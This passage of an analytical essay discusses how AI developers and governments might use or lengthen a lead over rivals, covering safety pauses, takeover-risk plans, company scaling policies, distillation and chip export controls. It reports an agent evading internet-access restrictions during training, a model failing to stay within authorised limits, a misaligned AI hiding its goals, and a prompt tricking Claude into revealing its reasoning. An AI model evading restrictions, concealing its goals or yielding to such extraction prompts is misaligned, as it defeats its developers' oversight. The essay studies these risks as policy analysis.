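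The threat would also become less effective with time. Better algorithms and chips don't depend on any particular data centre, so developers would eventually need less computing power, at fewer recognisable sites, to reach the same level. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage could delay superintelligence but not prevent it permanently. They still consider deterrence worth studying, because a delay would give researchers and governments time, and because racing, like deterrence, creates a risk of nuclear war. They can't say which risk is larger.

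Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would act on the threat now. Many officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis over a threatened change in the balance of power. They think a government would be most likely to take that risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

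A follower may not be able to see the leader's advantage growing in time to respond. Governments can count planes and missiles, but their estimates of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong. In the example where research runs at five times the normal pace, the leader's advantage would grow from a factor of 2 to a factor of 8 in the first two months. A follower that needed those two months to confirm this growth would have to choose between attacking early on weak evidence and waiting until an attack might no longer help.

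## Spending a lead on safety

A leader can use up its lead by slowing down for safety research instead of using it against a rival. People who favor this agree with the act-now claim that a lead is useful only while it lasts.

### Amodei's example

Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could perhaps spend six months making sure its own systems were safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, he saw no good options, because Americans would have to worry about both unsafe Chinese systems and Chinese domination. He agreed with opponents of regulation that China would jump ahead if America simply slowed down. But racing to build a lead also leaves less time for care, so he wanted export controls to widen the lead, though he admitted that the whole approach might be futile.

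His example assumes a two-year lead, spends six months of it on safety and keeps 18 months in reserve. CAISI estimated in 2026 that the lead was six to eight months. A quarter of that is six to nine weeks, and spending the full six months would leave two months at best. The longest Chinese lag that Epoch AI has found since 2023 is 14 months, which is also well short of two years.

Amodei was also talking about a country's lead. He pointed out that one law can bind all American companies, while nothing comparable binds the United States and China. A company that paused alone for six months would probably lose its place to an American competitor long before a Chinese one.

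### Greenblatt's plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts responses to misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers didn't intend) by how much political will they need. Each plan gives safety researchers a different amount of time.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments that cooperate closely | 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
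| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team in a company that gives it little support | Whatever it can do with limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. These are one researcher's guesses, but the gap between them shows how much he thinks time and commitment matter. He still recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and managers of AI companies.

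In Plan C, the leading company uses its lead to try to make its AI systems trustworthy enough to take over the remaining safety work, including making their successors safe. It doesn't expect to solve the whole safety problem in that time. It would also need to keep some of its lead for after the systems take over. Otherwise they would have to race a rival from the start, under the same pressure to cut corners that their developers faced.

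### Plan C in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. In the main scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group thinks it would otherwise arrive in that world in about 2030. It calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Shorter scenarios cover the alternatives, including "Plan C: burn the lead".

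AI 2040's plans don't exactly match Greenblatt's, although he contributed to it. In his Plan C a company spends its own lead, while in AI 2040 a US president elected in 2028 spends the country's. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, described the plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Under this plan, American companies keep racing China and hand more and more of their research to AI systems, but the government imposes rules that slow them down. The slowdown can't last more than a few months, because the government won't let China win. Researchers use the time to work on alignment (giving AI systems the intended goals) and control (preventing damage by systems that may have other goals).

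The project's authors prefer this to an unrestrained race but consider it a bad plan. Without an agreement or a shutdown, Kokotajlo worries most that people will lose control of AI, that a few people will gain too much power through it, and that the United States and China will go to war. A pause of a few months mainly addresses the first worry. The companies or the president would still end up controlling a superintelligence, and China would still have reason to fear it.

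The verified agreement in Plan A is meant to deal with all three. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that both countries would control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them into data centres that the other side can inspect. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A secret programme using the rest would need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage. The agreement could therefore provide about ten years, compared with a few months from the lead.

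But the lead can be used without China's consent. The project gives something like Plan A only a 5 to 20 per cent chance, and Kokotajlo thinks that even if it happened, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15 per cent. Astral Codex Ten expects any agreement to come under strain, and mentions that New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, was in trouble by 2023 and expired in 2026.

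The monitoring technology would also take one to two years to prepare. A government that used a lead of a few months to negotiate would run out of time before it could verify a deal, unless somebody had already built the technology. In the project's Plan C scenario, the talks fail because the United States won't let China check whether Americans are complying.

### Whether a few months are enough

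Kokotajlo thinks three months would be nowhere near enough to solve alignment. A capable AI system with the wrong goals might realise this and hide it until it no longer needed to, so researchers can't simply test for failures and fix them. He also expects several changes in how developers build AI before superintelligence, some of which may require researchers to stop and repeat a training run. Some precautions would also slow training itself. He thinks the total delay would probably be more than a year, and he isn't sure that even a decade would be enough for human researchers working alone.

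Supporters of a short pause answer that people wouldn't be working alone. By the time the leader paused, its AI systems might do research many times faster than people do. How much this helps depends on how much of the work people still have to do themselves. If that share is h, and AI systems do the rest m times as fast, the work as a whole goes

1 / (h + (1 − h)/m)

times as fast. Suppose people have to do a fifth of it. With AI systems ten times as fast as people, a three-month pause is worth about 11 months of ordinary research. With systems 100 times as fast, it is still worth only 14 months. If people have to do just a twentieth, the same faster systems turn three months into about four years.

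The case for a short pause depends less on how fast the AI systems are than on how far people can trust them without checking, but the purpose of the pause is to establish that trust. Kokotajlo thinks a billion AI researchers running at 100 times human speed could plausibly solve alignment in a few years, provided they are already trustworthy and about as capable as human researchers.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, doubts that even this would work. Zvi quotes him in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* as expecting people working with AI systems on alignment to reach wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer would probably be to stop trying to build superintelligence with modern methods, and he doesn't expect people to listen to it. He was talking about a plan that allows a decade, so he presumably thinks less of a pause of a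 few months.

Researchers would also need to know what to work on during the pause. The forum post *Have we already lost?* (2026) describes the plan its author thinks many people in AI safety were following in 2024. They would first "buy time to burn", then get useful work out of AI systems, and then turn that work into technical and political solutions. The last step got the least attention, and many people hoped to improvise it. A leader with three months has too little time to use the first month deciding what to study. However, the author thinks improvised alignment of current systems has gone a fair bit better than expected.

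None of this makes a short pause worse than no pause, and supporters don't claim that such a pause would make AI safe. Greenblatt works on the weaker plans partly because the world may never get a stronger one. In July 2026, Zvi thought the world was mostly still on the path to Plan D, which in AI 2040 means racing to superintelligence.

Kokotajlo also accepts the dependence argument, so he thinks the United States could get more time than its measured lead suggests. He now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

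People who don't expect superintelligence soon have a different objection. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Zvi also quotes, finds the scenario implausible. If he is right, a country that used up its lead would lose sales and perhaps some military advantage to prepare for a danger still far away. Zvi disagrees with Lee's premise but says that anyone who accepts it should oppose Plan A. The same reasoning counts against Plan C, though a pause of a few months would sacrifice much less.

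### When to spend the lead

A leader that plans to let followers catch up needs to know how far behind they are. Estimates of GLM-5.2's lag ranged from three and a half months to seven, depending on the test. A leader that believed the higher figure might plan a five-month pause and lose its place before the pause ended. If it planned for the lower figure instead, it might give up half the time it could have had. Followers' unreleased models add to the uncertainty.

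The leader also has to choose when to pause. A later pause is more useful in some ways, because the leader will have better AI systems to help with the research and can study systems more like the ones it is worried about. But those systems are also more dangerous, and the lead may be gone by then.

Suppose that each month of delay makes a month of safety work more valuable by a fraction g, while the lead shrinks by a fraction h. Suppose also that there is a chance p each month that the opportunity to pause disappears, for example because a rival makes a sudden advance or somebody steals the weights. If these are all small, waiting is worthwhile as long as

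g > h + p.

If g is 5 per cent and both h and p are 2 per cent, the leader gains about 1 per cent a month by waiting. If p is really 4 per cent, it loses about 1 per cent a month, and the chance that it can still pause after two years is about 38 per cent.

The leader can get some idea of g from its own research, but it has little evidence about p until the opportunity is gone. It could postpone a pause every month because the next month seemed better, without ever deciding against pausing. Its managers have another reason to wait, since a company that carries on has new models to sell. Even a leader that reaches its chosen moment may no longer want to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that have let safety fall too far behind prefer to continue.

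AI development could go faster after a pause than before it, because computing capacity would keep growing in the meantime. The world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, according to an Epoch AI figure cited by 80,000 Hours, so it would grow by about a third during a three-month pause. That effect is modest, but Kokotajlo worries more about a long agreement, during which computing power could grow 10 or even 100 times. Plan A would therefore have the two countries destroy the new data centres if the agreement collapsed.

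The holder of a lead can resist the temptation to put off a pause by writing down in advance what would trigger one. AI companies have done something like this in their safety policies.

### Company rules that depend on rivals

According to *Have we already lost?*, the preferred way to gain time in 2024 was through voluntary commitments, in which a company would promise to stop if its models became dangerous before its safeguards were ready. A distant second choice was to win the race by enough to have many months to spare.

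Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the best-known commitment of this kind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. That pledge was meant to apply whether or not Anthropic had a lead, but Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy therefore constrains Anthropic least when the race is closest, which is when the single-winner model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts the most dangerous haste.

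OpenAI's Preparedness Framework depends on rivals in a different way. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce any adjustment and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause concerns safeguards rather than speed, and a follower can trigger it without overtaking OpenAI, by releasing a dangerous enough system.

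Such rules are fairly easy to defend for misuse. If criminals can already download an unprotected model that helps them attack computer networks, strict limits on an equally capable model won't stop them. The rules are harder to defend for loss of control, because a rival's careless release doesn't make it safer for OpenAI to train a system that might escape. The usual argument for Anthropic's condition is that a careful company that stops alone gives its place to a less careful one. That may be true, but every company near the frontier can make the same argument about the others.

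### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic used a lead to improve other people's security. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing instead of selling the model to everyone. The aim was for these organisations to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software.

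The head start over other American companies was short, since UK AISI recorded a large jump in hacking ability in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same month. The head start over open-weight models, which anyone can download, lasted longer. In July, Kimi K3 was still much less reliable at simulated attacks than the best closed models. Defenders therefore had at least three months before an open-weight model came close, though finding a flaw is quicker than getting every user to install the repair.

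A few months were useful here because the partners already knew how to use the time. They could check whether a repair worked, and each repair made somebody safer even if they never finished the rest. Alignment researchers have no comparable list of faults, and the ones they most need to find may be hidden. The project also set Anthropic back less than a pause in development would have. The company gave up some early sales but could continue its own research, so it lost little of its technical lead.

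### The September proposals

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

He still tied the pace to the lead over China. The rule that Qian quotes sets the limit at the whole lead, rather than the quarter of it in his 2025 example. Even the whole lead is shorter than the year or more that Kokotajlo thinks alignment would need.

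Other executives responded quickly. Sam Altman agreed the frontier needed pacing and promised OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", as the Indian news agency ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg suggested an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. President Trump rejected new guardrails on AI. The specific promises covered evaluators, which could make a later slowdown easier to verify, but not the pace of development.

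Within two weeks, OpenAI did stop some of its work. After an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access, the company said it would pause training and other work with tools for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters. OpenAI made these decisions because it had trouble controlling its systems, apparently without first working out how much of a lead it could give up. The decisions are evidence against the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop, but they don't show that a company would stop for months.

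Governments also acted, but none of their measures limited how fast AI could be developed. On 25 September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Four days later, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The November restriction on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad may lengthen the lead, but it doesn't require American companies to spend the extra time on safety.

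## Slowing the erosion instead of outrunning it

Most people who say that a leader must hurry treat erosion as something it can't change. Leopold Aschenbrenner didn't, since he wanted American laboratories to lock down their research, and the catch-up model supports him on this point. Besides raising its own speed, a leader can make copying harder, and its government can slow followers' own research by keeping chips scarce. With the same illustrative values as before, the time lead settles at these lengths:

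| Change | Lead over pure copier | Lead over mixed follower |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 2.4 months |
| Leader doubles its speed | 4 months | 3.2 months |
| Follower's own research slows by half | 4 months | 3.2 months |
| Copying becomes half as effective | 8 months | 4.8 months |
| Both of the last two | 8 months | 6.4 months |

Halving the follower's ability to copy helps far more than doubling the leader's speed, but the leader would have only half of that gain after about five and a half months. The model leaves out the resources needed to make copying harder and whether anyone knows how to do it.

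### Guarding weights and research

In May 2025 Anthropic said it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. If the limit were one megabit per second, a thief would need about six months to copy out a two-terabyte model, and by then followers would probably have something as good. The limit also slows down employees who move large files for ordinary work, and it doesn't stop people from passing on training methods they remember.

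Companies protect their methods mostly by telling fewer people about them. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted which employees could see its sensitive algorithms. While the company was developing its reasoning model o1, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared offices. The secrecy may have kept competitors from starting sooner, though DeepSeek still previewed its own reasoning model soon after o1 launched. But if Ronald Gilson was right that Silicon Valley did well because knowledge moved freely between firms, a laboratory that keeps knowledge from moving between its teams loses some of the same benefit.

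The American government removed its export control on model weights in November 2026 as part of a new rule on chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The control dated from January 2025, and the government had never enforced it. A thief would not have applied for an export licence anyway, so the removal matters mainly to American companies that want to run their models abroad.

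### Making copying harder

A teacher model's reasoning steps are especially useful to a student model, so companies hide them. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes how Anthropic has made its models summarise their reasoning. Anthropic caught one prompt telling Claude that it was in a debugging session and should repeat its earlier reasoning word for word. Summaries give a student less to imitate, though it can still learn from the final answers. Summaries also make it harder for customers to see where an answer went wrong, and for outside researchers to check whether a model's reasoning matches its behaviour.

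Companies also ban accounts and block the internet addresses of known copiers. Chinese developers get around this through resellers called "transfer stations", and the NSA, CISA and FBI say some use software that switches to another route as soon as one is blocked. Some developers buy logs of conversations that legitimate customers had with American models, and blocking new accounts can't prevent that.

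Detection works best against large volumes, but a useful dataset can be small. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a university team that selected about 5,000 answers from o1. The team turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages and used those to further train an Alibaba model. An ordinary business customer could easily send 5,000 requests. A dataset that size can teach a model a narrow skill, though it can't replace the millions of exchanges that American companies complain about.

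The three agencies also recommend that companies subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so that the copied data is worth less. This could work against a careless copier, but the agencies report that Chinese companies test the quality of the answers they receive in order to spot such changes. When the suspicion is wrong, an honest customer gets worse answers without knowing it.

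Their other main recommendation is for American companies to share what they find. If a developer splits its requests evenly among Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, each provider sees only a quarter of them. The major laboratories had already promised to work together on this earlier in 2026. Nobody has published a good measure of the results. Anthropic attributed many more exchanges to DeepSeek and Moonshot in September than in February, which could mean that the defences were failing or that detection had improved. The best sign of success is still an unnamed source's claim that the defences were partly to blame for Z.ai's missed release date in November.

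NDTV points out that distillation isn't illegal, so the law gives companies little help. American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. China's commerce ministry later threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Some Chinese developers have since asked their regulator where the boundaries are, so the pressure has had at least some effect on them.

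### Anthropic's plan for a longer lead

The most ambitious proposal for slowing the erosion is Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It expects transformative AI, which it pictures as a "country of geniuses in a data center", by 2028, and the paper describes two versions of that year.

In the first scenario, American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing. Democracies use this time to set rules for AI, and the United States has more leverage with Beijing. In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for that by using AI more widely in its economy and armed forces, and sells cheap data centres and models around the world.

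Anthropic wants the US government to do three things. The first is to tighten chip controls by spending more on enforcement, stopping smuggling and the rental of American chips in foreign data centres, and closing gaps in the rules on chipmaking equipment. The second is to act against distillation, including by passing a law that clearly forbids it and making it easier for companies and the government to share information. The third is to support exports of American AI, so that other countries don't come to depend on China's.

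Chips come first because Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories have the talent but not the computing power. It cites estimates that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that, with stricter controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. It adds that distillation requires chips, so chip controls would reinforce measures against distillation.

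The lower end of the 12-to-24-month range is plausible. The Institute for Progress estimates that each doubling of computing power is worth a little over three months. At that rate, an 11-fold advantage would give a lead of about 11 months without distillation, but a 24-month lead would take an advantage of roughly 170-fold, which nobody is forecasting. Anthropic expects more computing power to yield better methods, and AI systems to help build their successors, so it could reply that this rule of thumb will stop working. Most arguments for a decisive lead depend on this same acceleration, which is disputed.

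Anthropic warns that the window for locking in the lead "will not necessarily remain open for long". This is a version of the act-now claim, but it recommends export controls, which are much milder than an attack and which a later government could reverse. The urgency is also reasonable, because a chip that reaches China this year will still be training models in 2028, and a late export control can't undo earlier sales.

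Anthropic also expects that if Chinese models are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will release models faster and with fewer precautions, and governments will avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. The paper adds that Chinese developers currently take less care. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When American government testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

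### Chip controls up to December 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later it banned sales to other countries if the chips were for a company based in China, but it wasn't clear whether the ban covered renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the world's biggest importers of AI chips because data centres there could rent computing power to Chinese customers (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026).

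The Commerce Department moved to close this route with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that provides companies based in China with computing power equivalent to at least about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips of similar speed, so the threshold is low enough to affect serious training runs. However, officials will decide on each licence separately, and the rule exempts systems that recommend products and posts to users.

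Several other measures changed in the same weeks.

| Measure | What happened | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips to Chinese companies abroad | Licence rule from 19 November | In force, with 90 days for existing services to get a licence |
| Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | New licence requirement | In force, with an exception for American companies |
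| Export control on model weights | Removed | No longer exists |
| Nvidia's sales of licensed H200 chips to China | Nvidia stopped them | Its own decision |
| Tracking the location of chips | Nvidia will require it of some foreign cloud companies | Announced |
| AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts | Senior lawmakers agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill | Not yet law |

The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over changes to export rules, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track where their chips are, and the Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Their chances are good, since Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, as Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer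 to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

The measured lead shows little benefit from four years of controls. Epoch AI's estimates of the Chinese lag have moved up and down since 2023 without clearly growing. But China might have caught up without the controls, and Chinese executives suggest that the controls hurt. DeepSeek's chief executive has told investors about a chip shortage, and Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge".

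### Objections to the plan

Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. Chip controls weaken its Chinese competitors, a law against distillation would protect its product, and export support would help sell it. The Decoder also noted that the paper appeared during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip rules. Opponents of the controls have interests too, above all Nvidia, which led the lobbying against an earlier chip bill in 2025. Both sides' arguments therefore have to be judged on their merits.

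A more substantial worry is that controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted for export limits on satellites in 1998 says that foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them that way, and that the American industry suffered. He sees the same thing starting to happen with chips, because Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

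Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on its chip industry years before the controls, and that it still can't get the most advanced chipmaking machines or make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Both sides' figures can be right. If the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, it more than triples in a year, so a company that less than doubles its output in that time still falls behind. The importance of the satellite example depends on when powerful AI arrives. If it comes in 2028, a Chinese chip industry that matures in 2035 is a minor drawback. If it takes 20 years, the United States may have given up its largest foreign market and its influence over Chinese developers for a few extra months.

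Enforcement has been poor. American prosecutors have accused three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) mentions reports that Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny in Washington, made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. The Chip Security Act might not fix this. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the version a House committee passed in March doesn't require random inspections, so a smuggler could move chips back before the inspectors came. The bill also gives the government up to a year to require security features on exported chips. But imperfect controls can still help. By the same rule of thumb as before, halving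 China's computing power would add about three months to the American lead.

The November rule may not survive in its present form, and it is hard to lock in anything with a policy that changes so often. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used to say it had no authority over renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to grant it that authority. The House passed such a bill in January by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate did not. The department now claims that much of this renting has been illegal since 2023, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable. WilmerHale also sees signs of a split inside the government, because the announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that in the same week Trump suggested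 China might buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best.

Allies bear some of the burden of export controls. Chip designers based in Israel face immediate disruption unless they already have American approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), and the Dutch company ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. These customers and suppliers would have the best reason to design American parts out of their products.

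China also has ways to respond. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, and the two countries' trade truce expires in January. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was also due to expire in November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Xi still gave Trump an unusually warm welcome that week. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The new controls evidently didn't make an agreement on AI impossible, though this one requires little of either side.

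### Whether a longer lead calms or tempts

Anthropic's claim that close races discourage caution fits the single-winner model of Armstrong and colleagues. But in Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader who is 12 to 24 months ahead, the margin Anthropic wants, would rather race than slow down.

A longer national lead also doesn't reduce competition within the United States. Chip controls can't put Anthropic further ahead of OpenAI or Google, and Google, not a Chinese company, prompted OpenAI's "code red". A two-year lead over China would remove one excuse for haste and make it much easier to defend a law that slowed all American companies. Without such a law, the companies would probably keep rushing to compete with one another.

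The lead would also be more useful for things other than safety. Anthropic expects it to deter aggression and give the United States leverage over Beijing on trade and strategic competition. Marc Trachtenberg thinks the atomic build-up of the early 1950s made American policy more assertive, and an AI lead could have a similar effect. A government with an 18-month lead may use it to win disputes with China and postpone safety work.

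All of this looks like decline from Beijing, and decline can give a state a motive for preventive action. A lead that stayed at 12 months would be less alarming than one that grew, as it does in Anthropic's preferred scenario. A growing lead would give China more reason to sabotage American projects while it still could. Levy's reasoning about fast decline suggests that a leader worried about this should aim for a roughly stable lead that is long enough to allow some caution, and should say early what it will share later. Trump's remark about selling Blackwell chips in a few years could serve that purpose, if Beijing believed it.

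### What secrecy costs

Hiding how a model works does much less harm than hiding what it can do. An outside evaluator can test a model for dangerous abilities without seeing its weights or learning how the company trained it. If the company also hides the model, nobody outside can warn that it is dangerous. Legislators and journalists would be debating public models while the company used one several months more advanced.

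The few people who could use the private model would gain power over everyone else, including the government meant to supervise them. Rendall and colleagues' worry about a dictator applies even more to a monopoly the public doesn't know about. Governments could reduce this danger by insisting that their own testers see models before companies use them internally, but that does little good if the government itself is abusing its access.

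Restraint also becomes harder to prove, because rivals can't tell a company that has secretly paused from one that is secretly racing. This is why the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model could sustain joint pacing only if hidden progress was discovered soon enough. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's patent race, by contrast, firms rushed less when they couldn't see how close a rival was. Visibility seems to help when both sides would rather slow down together and each mainly needs to know that the other has, but it seems to make them more nervous when each simply wants to be first.

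Some of the tools for controlling chips could also show that a country is holding back, without revealing its methods. Records of where chips are and who is using them would show roughly how much computing power a country could put into training, and an agreement to slow down would need the same information. The Chip Security Act would provide it only to the American government, and only about American chips sent abroad. China would want to see inside American data centres too, and in the AI Futures Project's Plan C the talks break down over that demand.
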